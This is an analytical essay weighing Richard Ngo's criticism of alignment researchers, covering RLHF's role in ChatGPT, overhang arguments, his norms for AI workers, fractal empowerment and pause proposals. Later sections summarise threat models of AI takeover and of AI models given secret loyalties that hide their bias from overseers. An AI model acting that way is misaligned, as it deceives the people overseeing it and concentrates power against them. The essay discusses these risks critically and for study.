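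Irving changed this when he arrived from OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Irving "tipped the balance" towards language models. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, thought language had limited value for an AI with no experience of the world. Irving argued that text already contains the knowledge of people who do have that experience. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which the team presented in its paper as a way to improve alignment. Ngo says Sparrow was important for Gemini, Google's later family of models.

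This is Ngo's clearest case of one alignment researcher speeding up one company, and a published history supports it. But ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would surely have pushed Google into chatbots anyway. Assuming ChatGPT would have launched on the same date without him, Irving probably brought DeepMind's work forward by no more than two or three years.

Ngo also remembers people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer path to AGI than reinforcement learning. He thinks this was insincere, because someone who feared reinforcement learning shouldn't have pioneered RLHF. That inference seems weak, because someone could honestly fear an agent trained from scratch to win games much more than a model that first learned from human text and was then adjusted using human ratings. Marks still thinks language models have turned out safer than the likely alternatives.

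### Anthropic

Anthropic's first paper was titled "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment". The company's researchers wanted to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote that researchers used to have an excuse for not working on alignment directly, because there were no capable, general-purpose AIs to study, but that this excuse no longer applied.

Ngo points out that the researchers built an assistant so that they would have one to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. He finds it absurd to call building Claude's predecessor "tackling" alignment, and says he doesn't know which of them were sincere. The paper supports his claim that alignment and capabilities research had become almost the same activity, since a model has to be capable to be helpful. But you can't test a method for aligning language assistants without a language assistant.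 Anthropic's choice to build one is easier to defend if the experiments taught people something that would also apply to much more capable AIs.

Ngo thinks Anthropic largely failed that test. He argues that it handed more and more of the work of checking AIs to other AIs, instead of developing ways for people to do it. In its Constitutional AI method, for example, an AI replaces some of the human raters. He suspects that Anthropic now relies on AI help so heavily that it can't reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it, though he offers this as an impression and gives no test results. He also praises some of the company's work, especially its early attempts to understand how neural networks work inside, and credits it for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

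### Harmlessness and politics

Ngo also complains that "harmless" in Anthropic's early work often meant politically acceptable. He says the main examples of harmful behaviour in the company's second assistant paper were gender bias, calling mentally ill people "crazy" and giving opinions on gay marriage. A later paper listed six kinds of harm. By his count, three were ideological, two were common pretexts for censorship, and only the leaking of personal data was clearly non-partisan.

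Ngo thinks AI companies copied this approach from social media platforms, including the team name "Trust and Safety". He also cites a finding that GPT-4o's stated preferences imply that it values a Nigerian life about 20 times as much as an American one. He expects OpenAI would have done much more about it if the ratio had been reversed.

Ngo's count depends on how he classifies the harms. One of his three ideological categories is the generation of extremist texts, which could include recruiting material for terrorists. He says OpenAI's early restrictions began when it tried to stop users from generating pornographic stories, especially about children, and hardly anyone would call that ideological. He admits that he doesn't know what caused the GPT-4o result and that he has paid relatively little attention to this subject since leaving OpenAI. A passage he quotes in a footnote suggests that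 models learn their default worldview from the text that was online when developers collected it. If so, a model could have political biases that no safety team wanted.

### Would ChatGPT have taken off without RLHF?

The alignment community's biggest contribution to the AI boom was probably RLHF, so Ngo's causal claim depends heavily on how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT. Christiano has written that ChatGPT's effect "would have been very similar" if OpenAI had used only supervised learning on good dialogues, in which the model learns to copy examples of good answers and nobody rates the answers it writes.

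Ngo replies with a result from OpenAI's blog post on InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. How much this shows depends on which GPT-3 model the raters saw. OpenAI calls it only "GPT‑3" in the sentence Ngo quotes. Ngo adds in square brackets that this model had already had supervised fine-tuning, and cites the first figure in the InstructGPT paper.

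A GPT-3 model straight out of pretraining has only learned to continue text, so if InstructGPT beat that version, the result might just mean that any training in following instructions helps a lot, which Christiano could easily accept. The result is much better evidence that human judgements added something important if the larger model had already learned from good examples. The blog post's sentence therefore can't refute Christiano without Ngo's addition.

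Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, objected that the smaller model was probably overfitted to its raters, because OpenAI had trained it to please them. If those raters liked long, confident answers, for example, the model would have learned to write them, and might have done less well with the public. Ngo found this plausible but didn't think it changed his point much. But the result may exaggerate how much RLHF improved the model for ordinary users.

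Ngo also mentions Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which gave some fairly unhinged answers and which he says wasn't trained with RLHF. This suggests that RLHF made chatbots more pleasant, although Sydney is only one example and may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways. Ngo's best evidence comes from Hassabis, who had expected Sparrow to fail because the method seemed too easy, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis was talking about what worked for his team, but he had started out sceptical.

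Even if RLHF made ChatGPT much better, its effect on the timing of the AI boom depends on how likely a version without it was to flop, and how long a rival would then have taken to release a good one. If the chance of a flop was 50% and the delay would have been a year, RLHF brought the boom forward by six months on average. If the chance was 10% and the delay six months, the figure is about 18 days. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the debate offers real ones.

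Ngo does have a good argument that the rival would most likely have been another team of alignment researchers, who were also telling themselves that someone else would do the work. Suppose three such teams were doing similar work. Stopping one might have delayed the boom by a month, but stopping all three might have delayed it by two years. Each team could truthfully say that it made little difference, even though together they would have caused most of the acceleration. Ngo calls this a colossal coordination failure.

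Other people would have made the same advances eventually. One commenter pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many academics would still have been working on AI. Ngo partly accepts this, since he thinks Hao is wrong to claim that large language models could only have come from OpenAI. He also gives an example that shows roughly how long restraint can delay an advance. A researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became mainstream, and a year is a long time in this field. As Ngo understands it, she didn't publicise the technique widely because she was worried about speeding up AI.

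### Slower later?

Some alignment researchers made the more ambitious argument that faster progress now would make AI safer by slowing progress later. An overhang exists when people have resources that could greatly improve AI but haven't used them, so someone might use them all at once and cause a dangerous jump. Christiano argued that investing more in language model agents early would use up the easy improvements and significantly slow later progress. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly.

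Suppose the available hardware limits AI capability to a ceiling that starts at zero and rises by 10 points a year, and AI becomes dangerous at 100 points. If researchers always use all the hardware, AI reaches 100 after ten years of steady progress. If they hold AI at 20 points until year eight and then catch up by year ten, it becomes dangerous on the same date but goes from 20 to 100 in two years. Faster early progress is safer in this example because it gives people more warning without making AI dangerous any sooner.

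That conclusion depends on the ceiling rising at a fixed rate. If impressive AIs attract so much investment that the ceiling rises by 20 points a year, AI becomes dangerous after five years. Ngo thinks something like this has happened. According to figures he cites, AI investment made up 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and natural gas production.

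He also noticed that people in AI safety always seemed to assume that AI progress was limited by something other than what they were working on. Those who wanted better algorithms relied on hardware to hold progress back, while others found reasons to increase investment, improve public understanding or bring in more foreign researchers. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is whatever nobody in AI safety has decided to work on yet.

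Many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AIs could improve their own software very quickly without more hardware. If that happens, earlier software progress will have brought the danger closer. Ngo doesn't expect it, but he argues that people who do can't also rely on the old argument about hardware overhang. Marks agreed that the overhang arguments now look bad or half-baked. So did a commenter who had once found them extremely convincing and who disagreed with much of the rest of Ngo's post.

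Ngo's case is strongest when he criticises the reasoning used to justify faster AI progress, because he can do that without knowing what would have happened otherwise. He remembers Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce the compute overhang. When Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware, he concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have been lying, but he could also have changed his mind or never thought the argument through.

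### Did the benefits outweigh the costs?

Marks told Ngo that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, so he would have to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had ignored the benefits. He argued that today's AIs could do a great deal of damage but mostly refrain from it, that people can usually read a model's reasoning in ordinary language, and that models are useful for some tasks that are hard to score. He thought alignment work had probably contributed to all of this. He also thought any real progress on alignment would make AI easier to sell, so you can't condemn the research just because it had commercial value.

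Some researchers have become much more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. Transformer itself says some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

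Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought the field had mostly been lucky. He also conceded that he can't show that the researchers' work did more harm than good, because too much depends on what would have happened otherwise. He worries that the researchers can't show the opposite either, yet keep acting as if they could. He thinks Christiano's defence of his own work on RLHF fell far below Christiano's usual standards, and notes that the original version didn't mention ChatGPT.

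Ngo therefore wants people to treat an appeal to such hard questions as rationalisation unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. One commenter thought this would stop people from honestly comparing their options. This rule also seems hard to apply fairly, because "alignment researchers sped up AI" is itself a claim about what would have happened without them.

Ngo became less certain that people should have known better after a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, no supporter of OpenAI, had praised one of the early RLHF papers. Another reader clarified that the paper was a follow-up on summarising text, and that Yudkowsky liked it because it measured how its method breaks down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. That is a substantial concession, because people can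 make a reasonable bet without deceiving themselves.

The silence may also have had more ordinary causes than the ones Ngo emphasises. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff wrote that the company carefully monitored what researchers said in public and expected them to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal campaigning, and the former employee said the resistance came from middle managers who didn't understand that AGI might be close. This account supports Ngo's claim that people inside the companies weren't speaking freely, but it suggests that some were following instructions.

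### Were there better options?

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, thought the field's strategic mistakes had started well before the money arrived. MIRI had planned to build a self-improving, friendly AI with a small team that might have included only one philosopher. He argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have funded that plan. He concluded that humans in general are bad at strategy and philosophy, and that Ngo had been too generous to the early rationalists.

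Ngo asked how Wei Dai knew that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Wei Dai cited MIRI's earlier statements, the lack of any clear retraction that he could find, and what a former MIRI researcher had told him. Ngo suspected him of overstating the case. He also argued that the plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the mathematics of agency, and if that didn't work, MIRI would have had nothing dangerous to build. This is a good defence of doing the mathematics first, but it assumes that MIRI would have noticed if its mathematics was wrong.

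Kulveit said that at a retreat in early 2023, his group in Prague discussed improving language models by giving them space to think and tools for acting as agents. The group saw these as easy ways to make AI more capable, so it published nothing about them and kept working on theory. Kulveit said it got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He also pointed out that people admire Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI on principle, but would hardly have noticed him if he had been more cautious and never joined.

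Ngo replied that communities that do give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. He admitted that his own money and prestige came partly from OpenAI, and said this should make people more sceptical of his advice. Kulveit's example shows why restraint was hard to sustain, although his group has since found more funding. The example also supports the view that other people would have found many of these ideas anyway.

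*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, published anonymously, doubts that the community could have stopped the race. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could have promised each other to slow down, but other companies were close behind. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored only one point below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index of AI capabilities, and in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 caught up with OpenAI's o3. It also argues that safety advocates' strategy should depend on how many of them there are. If they need half of a company's staff to win an internal fight and have only 5%, they should recruit more people before starting one.

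This is a strong objection to the idea that alignment researchers could have halted the race in 2024 or 2025. It is less convincing for the years before ChatGPT, when far fewer companies were trying to build large chatbots and alignment researchers held key positions in the ones that were. If alignment researchers could ever have slowed AI down by refusing to work on it, it was probably during those years.

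### Ngo's own part in it

Ngo includes himself in the criticism. He writes that money, prestige and being close to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he did no better than Christiano at criticising it in public. When Altman made the overhang argument, Ngo avoided thinking about whether it was sincere. He also says he doesn't deserve much credit for resigning. The main catalyst was the end of Miles Brundage's team, after which Ngo could have stayed only with much less research freedom. His farewell message had been less specific about why he left.

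He has also retracted one of his accusations, in a note he added after readers pointed him to more evidence. He had written that Amodei, unlike Janus, was unwilling to hold back even the paper on scaling laws, which showed how language models improve as developers make them larger. An earlier passage in *What just happened?* still cites the paper's release as evidence that Amodei wasn't following a sensible plan, although Ngo says there that he doesn't know quite what to make of it. He hadn't shown the series to most of the people he named before publishing it, and had invited them to correct him.

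## What does Ngo propose instead of concentrated power?

Ngo wants more capable agents to make less capable ones stronger, so that no single person, company, government or AI ends up in charge. He hasn't set this view out in full anywhere, but he has described parts of it in a 2025 comment on LessWrong, in some norms at the end of a 2026 essay, and in replies to other people. When a reader asked which policies for governing AI he favoured, Ngo, posting as ricraz, replied in *ricraz's Shortform* that he had nothing substantive out on this. He said the closest thing was a talk, and warned that some of its arguments were "a bit sloppy".

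### Fractal empowerment

Ngo proposed what he called fractal empowerment when someone emailed him about what a pro-human ideology for the future might look like. He built it from three ideas. A fractal repeats the same pattern at every scale, so he hopes AIs will treat people the way a healthy mind treats its own weaker parts.

The first idea is that virtues like integrity and loyalty let weak agents combine into a strong one without giving up their own interests. Suppose three small kingdoms each have a strength of 4 and face an empire with a strength of 10. Together they can hold it off. But if the empire bribes one of them to stay out, it can defeat the other two and then turn on the one it bribed. The bribe fails if every king keeps his word to the others. Ngo thinks such virtues would have helped the rest of the world against European colonisers, and that people will need them when AIs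 try to conquer humanity. But loyalty also holds conquering armies together, so it only helps the weak if they have enough of it.

The second idea is that a strong agent that wants to help a weak one should try to increase the weak agent's power, not just its welfare. The third is a contract between generations, in which each generation treats the previous one as it hopes the next will treat it.

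Ordinary humans would form the core of a society that grows outwards towards increasingly advanced minds. Ngo compares them to the "inner child" in psychology, a young and not very bright part of a person that the rest looks after and empowers. The comparison is a little worrying because adults usually decide what empowering a child means.

Wei Dai asked whether empowering people is a good idea when competition for status can push their morality to extremes. His example was filial piety in China, which became so intense that someone was held up as a model for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make medicine for a sick parent. Ngo answered that one part of the person had seized control from the others, and that less fear and coercion would make this rarer. Wei Dai thought such people often feel no conflict. Ngo compared this to a dictator pointing to cheering crowds as proof that his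 country is united. Ngo may be right about some people, but his claim is very hard to test because he can read both protest and enthusiasm as signs of inner conflict.

### Conquest, homework and conscription

Ngo's main argument for focusing on power is that conquerors can easily pass themselves off as benefactors. He claims that the British conquered India with relatively little effect on the welfare of most Indians. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, which is contentious because a famine killed at least a million people in Bengal within about five years of the East India Company taking over tax collection there.

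Suppose an empire takes over a small kingdom but leaves its farms and temples alone. On a made-up scale from 0 to 100, the people's welfare falls from 60 to 59, while their control over their own laws, taxes and army falls from 80 to 5. The empire then builds a railway, welfare rises to 65, and the emperor says he has helped them. If his subjects judge him by how much power they have, he hasn't helped them until he gives some of it back.

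One reader asked why a conqueror couldn't fake this too, by promising to empower people later. Communist governments said that the dictatorship of the proletariat was a temporary stage, but it never ended. The reader also pointed out that people sometimes take away someone's freedom for good reasons, as when parents make children do their homework or countries under attack conscript soldiers.

Ngo agreed that the defence was imperfect, but thought it would make a dictatorship of the proletariat harder to set up, because its founders would have to explain why they were starting by taking power away. He also thought that temporary disempowerment is rarely necessary. For example, parents have many options between total freedom and extreme strictness, and he suspected it was no coincidence that the strictest approaches often backfire. He claimed that conscription happens disproportionately in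 wars fought for the wrong reasons.

The claim about conscription seems weak. Britain conscripted men to fight Nazi Germany, and in another comment Ngo lists opposing expansionist powers like the Nazis among robustly good policies. Schooling and conscription may differ from colonial rule because other people can check when the loss of freedom will end. Children leave school at a known age, and a parliament can end conscription after a war. The emperor's subjects had no end date and nobody to enforce one. If that's right, a conqueror's promise of future power is worth little unless somebody else can make him keep it.

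Empowering everyone also empowers dangerous people. Another commenter liked fractal empowerment but worried that biological design tools could let individuals create their own pandemics. Ngo's scheme partly answers this, because the strong are supposed to help the weak become more virtuous as well as more powerful. But a single person who didn't become virtuous could still do enormous harm with such tools.

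### A contract between generations

Ngo thinks that a group of new AIs strong enough to take everything from the humans who built them would have a reason not to, because stronger AIs will come later and could do the same to them. He adds that agents could form countless different coalitions, but they all share the same history. An obvious rule for them to agree on is therefore that newcomers respect the interests of those who came before.

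A critic objected that this kind of reasoning only works between agents who think alike. He described a game in which two players each get 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. Your expected payoffs are

Cooperate: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defect: 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p

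Cooperating is better only if p is above 75%. An AI far more capable than people may also think so differently from its successors that it can infer little about their choices from its own.

The game leaves out that generations act in order, which helps Ngo's argument because later AIs can see how earlier ones treated humans and respond to it. But the first powerful AIs would have no such record to inspect, and an AI that could build its successors to obey it wouldn't need a contract with them. As another commenter warned, decision theory can't replace alignment here, and an AI that doesn't care what later AIs do to it has no reason to keep the bargain.

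### Norms for the people building AI

Ngo's more practical proposals are for people who work on AI today. In the second part of *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers talked themselves into speeding up AI, and he ends by offering three standards of behaviour.

The first is to choose as if you were also deciding for many other people. Ngo compares people who argue from their marginal impact to a fund manager who admits that the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. Everyone else has the same plan, and each of them makes the bubble bigger. Others may also copy you, or reason their way to the same decision. If you aren't sure how much influence you have, he thinks it's worse to underestimate it, because then your actions matter more than you realised. Someone following this rule would be less likely to join an unethical company to reduce the harm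 it does, or to justify racing because "we're the good guys".

It isn't always clear which people you are choosing for, though. A researcher who joins an AGI company might be setting a rule for everyone in AI safety, or only for those willing to resign in public. The second rule sounds much better, and someone who wants the job will probably prefer it. Ngo admits the principle is blunt, especially for people in unusual situations.

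His second norm, meant to help with those cases, is that people should say publicly which beliefs a decision rests on, and admit it if those beliefs turn out to be false or they change their minds. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a group statement. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic wouldn't advance capabilities, the company's employees could have responded appropriately when it started advancing the frontier. He says none of them has publicly resigned over the change.

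Ngo's example is his own belief that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the researchers have high integrity. This is hard to disprove, because if a project went badly, he could always conclude that the researchers had less integrity than he thought. It would be more useful if he stated what result would make him stop.

The third norm is to be willing to give up money, prestige or power. MIRI, for example, kept its research private by default because it was worried about advancing capabilities. Ngo gives Christiano and Irving only some credit for leaving AGI companies to work in government, since they exchanged one kind of power for another. He isn't against people who care about alignment becoming powerful, as long as they are honest about it and their integrity matches their power. He doesn't think donations or a vegan diet are good evidence of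 integrity, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. He thinks standing up to powerful people when few others will is much better evidence.

Ngo wants individuals, rather than a committee, to enforce this by demanding honest public conversations and using what they learn to decide whom to work for, fund and associate with. His reason is that existing institutions aren't reliable enough to judge who has behaved well.

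That only works if outsiders can see who is following the norms. When another writer suggested that worried employees should stay at AI companies while refusing to work, campaigning internally and donating their salaries, Ngo objected that outsiders would struggle to verify most of this. They can easily tell when someone resigns. So his norms let each researcher see who else will stick to the agreement, as loyalty does for the three kings.

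Jan Kulveit doubted that many people could live this way. He thought that people who keep turning down money and status usually find their beliefs shifting until the rewards look justified, and that those who resist often do so by letting fear of doom override every other motive, which he called an internal dictatorship. This objection is awkward for Ngo, who holds that healthy minds are coalitions. Kulveit thought it would be better to fix the incentives. Ngo answered that he was mainly trying to reach the best people, since a few leaders who do this very well make it much easier for everyone else.

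### The movement to pause AI

Ngo is more enthusiastic about the people campaigning to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the alignment community, mainly because he thinks they have courage that the others lack. He doesn't accept the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that a pause would do more good later and that pausing voluntarily now could waste the opportunity. But he doubts that the movement understands politics well enough to tell which strategies could lead to a dictatorship.

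He was also disappointed by how the movement handled a split in 2026. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* explained why the international organisation PauseAI was cutting ties with its American namesake. One reason was that attacking people's character violated PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence. Ngo called it absurd to treat criticism of character as violence, because people can't cooperate ethically unless they can judge who is trustworthy. He was initially fairly sympathetic to the American group's leader, but added that he would have been less sympathetic had he remembered an earlier dispute in which she and her allies interpreted someone's memes as a call for violence.

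Another commenter suggested that organisations should comment only on what people have done and leave judgements of character to individuals. This suggestion fits Ngo's second norm better than his own comment does, since he distrusts group statements for much the same reason. PauseAI as an organisation could refuse to condemn anyone's character and still let its members speak for themselves.

### The case for central control

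PauseAI argues that no country or company will risk its competitive advantage by stopping for long while others carry on, so it wants a global pause set by an international treaty. Ngo's norms don't obviously solve this problem, because they bind only the people who accept them.

The problem gets worse if a single reckless developer can cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies each have a 2% chance of causing one in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is

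1 − (0.98)¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If Ngo's essay persuades seven of them to stop and the other three are just as careful, the risk falls to about 6%. But the companies that stop will probably be the most careful ones. If the remaining three each have a 10% chance, perhaps because they have hired the best of the newly available engineers, the total risk rises to 27%. In that case, norms that stop only the conscientious companies increase the risk, and the way to bring it close to zero is for somebody to stop everyone.

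In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, Aaron describes who that somebody could be. He and his colleagues at MIRI, who worked on the proposal, want an international body to monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. Countries that broke the treaty could face sanctions, or even the destruction of their AI infrastructure. Aaron admits that inspectors would struggle to distinguish dangerous work from harmless work, and that some methods of checking may not be feasible. He also argues that such governance has precedents.

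The MIRI researchers know that AI could help governments spy on and oppress people. In their proposal, they accept that this could produce extreme concentrations of power, but they think humanity would probably survive it. An AI that took control could permanently remove humanity's power, which they think would plausibly lead to extinction. Humanity might outlast a bad government, even if that took a century, but it couldn't recover from extinction. If you agree with them about the danger, it makes sense to accept a serious risk of tyranny to avoid a similar risk of extinction.

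The policy writer Samuel Hammond also argues that central authority can protect freedom. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that liberalism began when people deferred to a higher power so that they could keep their agency and stop killing each other. Hammond thinks AI companies now need something similar, because they say they are unprepared for AIs that rapidly improve themselves but feel unable to stop while their rivals keep going. He proposes that American companies share safety practices, pay for independent inspections and follow an agreed procedure for slowing down together, which is much milder than a world authority.

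### When the controller becomes the danger

The central controller could also be the one who seizes power. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a small group could use AI to take over a government. Officials might train military AIs to obey one leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might give its models secret loyalties, so that they appear to behave normally while working for that person. Attackers might hack many military systems at once.

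Singh argues that a coup needs soldiers who expect it to win, but an army of AIs with a fixed loyalty wouldn't wait to see which side was ahead. Other large projects need many people too. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million, all of whom have to think their work is at least acceptable.

People can also lose power gradually, without a coup. Governments currently have reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because citizens work, pay taxes and might rebel if they are unhappy. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, leaders would have much less reason to care what voters wanted. Hadshar expects that the forces that could gradually disempower all humans could also disempower nearly all of them and leave a few in control. This is a problem for fractal empowerment, because people need something to bargain with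 even if they are honest and keep their promises to each other.

Hadshar uses an invented story to show how central control can go wrong. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. The leading company gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the council's computers, advisers and security. The company's AIs subtly favour it, and nobody else has models good enough to detect this. Within a few years, the company's executives and those of another firm could seize control of the council but no longer need to.

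The council in this story builds and runs the most powerful AIs, whereas the body that MIRI's researchers want would mostly stop people from building them. An inspector who can close a data centre doesn't command millions of artificial workers, so Hadshar's story is a much stronger argument against a national AI project than against a treaty. But a treaty has its own dangers, because powerful countries might cheat in secret, and somebody would eventually have to decide when the ban ended and who could build first. The ban could last for decades, and people could fight over that decision throughout.

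Some people who aren't accelerationists also distrust such bodies. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reports that Janus, whom Ngo praises for keeping quiet about a way to make AI more capable, opposes a pause because it would give governments and committees more power. But leaving developers alone doesn't reliably spread power. Hadshar thinks the first project to automate AI research might gain a large and lasting lead, which could leave one company in charge without anyone appointing it.

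### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026), but it didn't ask anyone to stop immediately. As thezvi explains, its signatories wanted the ability to slow AI down later, and most still wanted AI to progress quickly. By September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had gone further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies agreed on shared safety standards, and as calling for international coordination.

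Ngo's nearest comment on such plans is about a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AIs do the work of making better AIs. He wrote that he had no strong opinion on whether trying to ban it was a good idea, but he thought the AI safety community wasn't trying harder because it felt too entangled with AGI companies and was afraid of offending them. That explains why some people might avoid the question, but it doesn't help a legislator decide whether to support a ban.

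Irving's argument for slowing down is the closest to Ngo's norms. He wrote that nobody at a frontier company should be doing capabilities research at the moment. He denied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. If he's right, individual restraint could spread without any central authority. Irving added that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. He also said that coordination across the industry would be much better than stopping alone, and that federal law could be better still and treaties even better, but that these might take years. thezvi wasn't yet convinced that companies should stop alone, though he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

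### Working with money and power

One reader replied to Ngo's essay with a post arguing that AI safety failed because it treated a political problem as an intellectual one, and that Ngo correctly diagnosed this mistake but repeated it by proposing another set of norms for intellectuals. The reader wanted to split the field into research, political and financial arms. Researchers could keep their high standards, while the other two arms dealt with governments and investors on realistic terms.

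The reader thought that political will to restrain AI companies was finally appearing, and that turning inwards would waste it. Insurers already price hazards, and governments have a mandate to prevent instability. People from the nuclear, biotechnology and financial industries know how to argue for rules about rare disasters. Companies would capture some of these rules, but even a flawed regulator has more influence than a blog post about better norms.

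This is a good objection, because a law can restrain people who have no integrity. Ngo could answer that alignment researchers first tried working with money and power, and ended up making excuses for the companies. The reader hoped to prevent this by giving the research arm authority over the other two, but didn't explain how. People who control the money rarely take orders from researchers, so the reader's plan needs a mechanism for holding power to account as much as Ngo's does.

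### What he leaves undesigned

Ngo has a rough list of things that institutions should protect. In a discussion with Wei Dai, he argued that several classical liberal goals are all good because they stop one group or idea from locking in its control. Democracy does this within a country, free speech does it for ideas, and economic growth gives later generations more choices. He conceded that many such rules of thumb break down when the danger is extinction, though fewer than people think. By 2026 he had become less confident in the old liberal norms and wrote that he was trying to work out new ones.

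Ngo also hasn't said who would inspect data centres, or what the inspectors could do if a company refused to let them in. Under his norms, employees would give up large salaries and criticise their bosses, but he hasn't designed anything to protect those who do. And if a powerful AI claims to be empowering people, somebody has to be able to check that claim and, if necessary, overrule the AI. The markets, auctions and votes in his theory of coalitional agency might help a group make such decisions, but only if its members can already hold each other to the result.

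Individual judgement also works badly when the facts are secret. An engineer deciding whether to join a company can't tell what its executives say in private or what its unreleased models can do. Without inspections or legal protection for whistleblowers, the engineer has to rely on what the company and its former employees choose to reveal. A developer that ignored all of Ngo's norms might lose some staff and donors, but the norms wouldn't stop it from training its next model.

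## What do Ngo's stories add to the essays?

Ngo's stories put readers inside situations that his essays describe from the outside. In one, a lonely programmer gradually merges with his AI assistants. In another, a boy discovers that his research serves the enemy he hoped to defeat. In a third, a space probe has to make a treaty with aliens. The stories show well why each decision would feel right to the character making it, but they are much weaker evidence about what will happen, because Ngo controls the plot.

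Ngo began writing fiction more than a year before he resigned from OpenAI. He dates the first of these stories to mid-2023 in *Stories*, his introduction to a LessWrong collection. He also publishes them in his newsletter, *Narrative Ark*, which has 26 issues according to Reletter. Only two or three of those issues carried new stories between his resignation and the announcement of the book in November 2025, so he probably wrote most of the book before he resigned.

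Ngo's *Book Announcement* describes the three new stories in his collection *The Gentle Romance*. "Lentando" follows a consultant whose copies struggle to hold the world together before someone deletes them. In "The Biggest Short", two traders get rich by buying and selling reputations while trying to protect their own. In "Kuhn's Ladder", a simulated utopia develops glitches that seem designed to stay hidden.

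Ngo values fiction because, as he writes in *Stories*, it "forces concreteness" about both the future and how people or AIs would experience it. He sorts his work into short stories about people, fables that explore an idea more directly, and "AI autofiction", which describes the world from a future AI's perspective. LessWrong's *Fiction* page quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point: "Nonfiction conveys knowledge, fiction conveys experience."

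### A man who keeps saying yes

Asimov Press published "The Gentle Romance" in January 2025, two months after Ngo resigned. Ngo told his newsletter readers that it was about living through the transition to utopia, and that he had put more time and effort into it than into any other story.

The main character wears augmented reality glasses but leaves the built-in AI assistant switched off, because he shudders at the thought of something watching and judging him. By the end he has given up his body, fused his mind with his wife's, joined a hivemind and chosen to help colonise the stars. He takes each step to solve a problem that most readers would also want to solve.

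| What bothers him | What he accepts |
|---|---|
| Every app has its own AI, and none of them knows what the others know | An assistant with access to everything his glasses have recorded |
| An old friend he has always liked is much quicker and wittier than he is | A stream of abstract images that he learns to read faster than text |
| He has no time to think about all the information he takes in | A model that tells him what he would conclude after longer thought |
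| The model sometimes sounds alien | A scanner that reads his thoughts directly |
| He feels uneasy about shutting down copies of parts of his mind | A surgical implant that can write memories into his brain |
| His brain is slower than the rest of his enlarged mind | Life without a body |

In the fifth and most revealing step, he worries that the copies might fear being shut down, and he would feel better if he could keep their memories. That requires an implant that can edit his mind as well as read it. So he grants the story's most dangerous permission out of kindness, after weeks of careful thought and with safeguards that make him check every edit two or three times.

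The third step changes him more subtly. The model of his future self, which he calls his meta-self, learns from the messages he records for it. When he hears it call him an idiot, as he often calls himself, he spends a few days recording only gentle messages. The meta-self becomes kinder, and he then finds it easier to be kind to himself. This is good for him, but the model is supposed to predict his thoughts, and by this point it also influences them, so its predictions may come true partly because he hears them.

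Something similar happens when he considers joining the hivemind. Part of him has always wanted to be exceptional and sees joining as surrender. He asks himself why, and decides that he only ever wanted to belong somewhere. That removes his last objection, and he joins. This looks like value systematization, though to him it feels like self-knowledge.

An essay could use arithmetic to show how small changes add up. If ten changes each preserve 90% of what a person cares about, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, remains at the end, even though no single change looked drastic. The story adds the temptation to keep changing. Ngo gives the man friends, a happy marriage and relief from years of shame, so readers want him to go on and may not notice how many decisions they have approved on his behalf.

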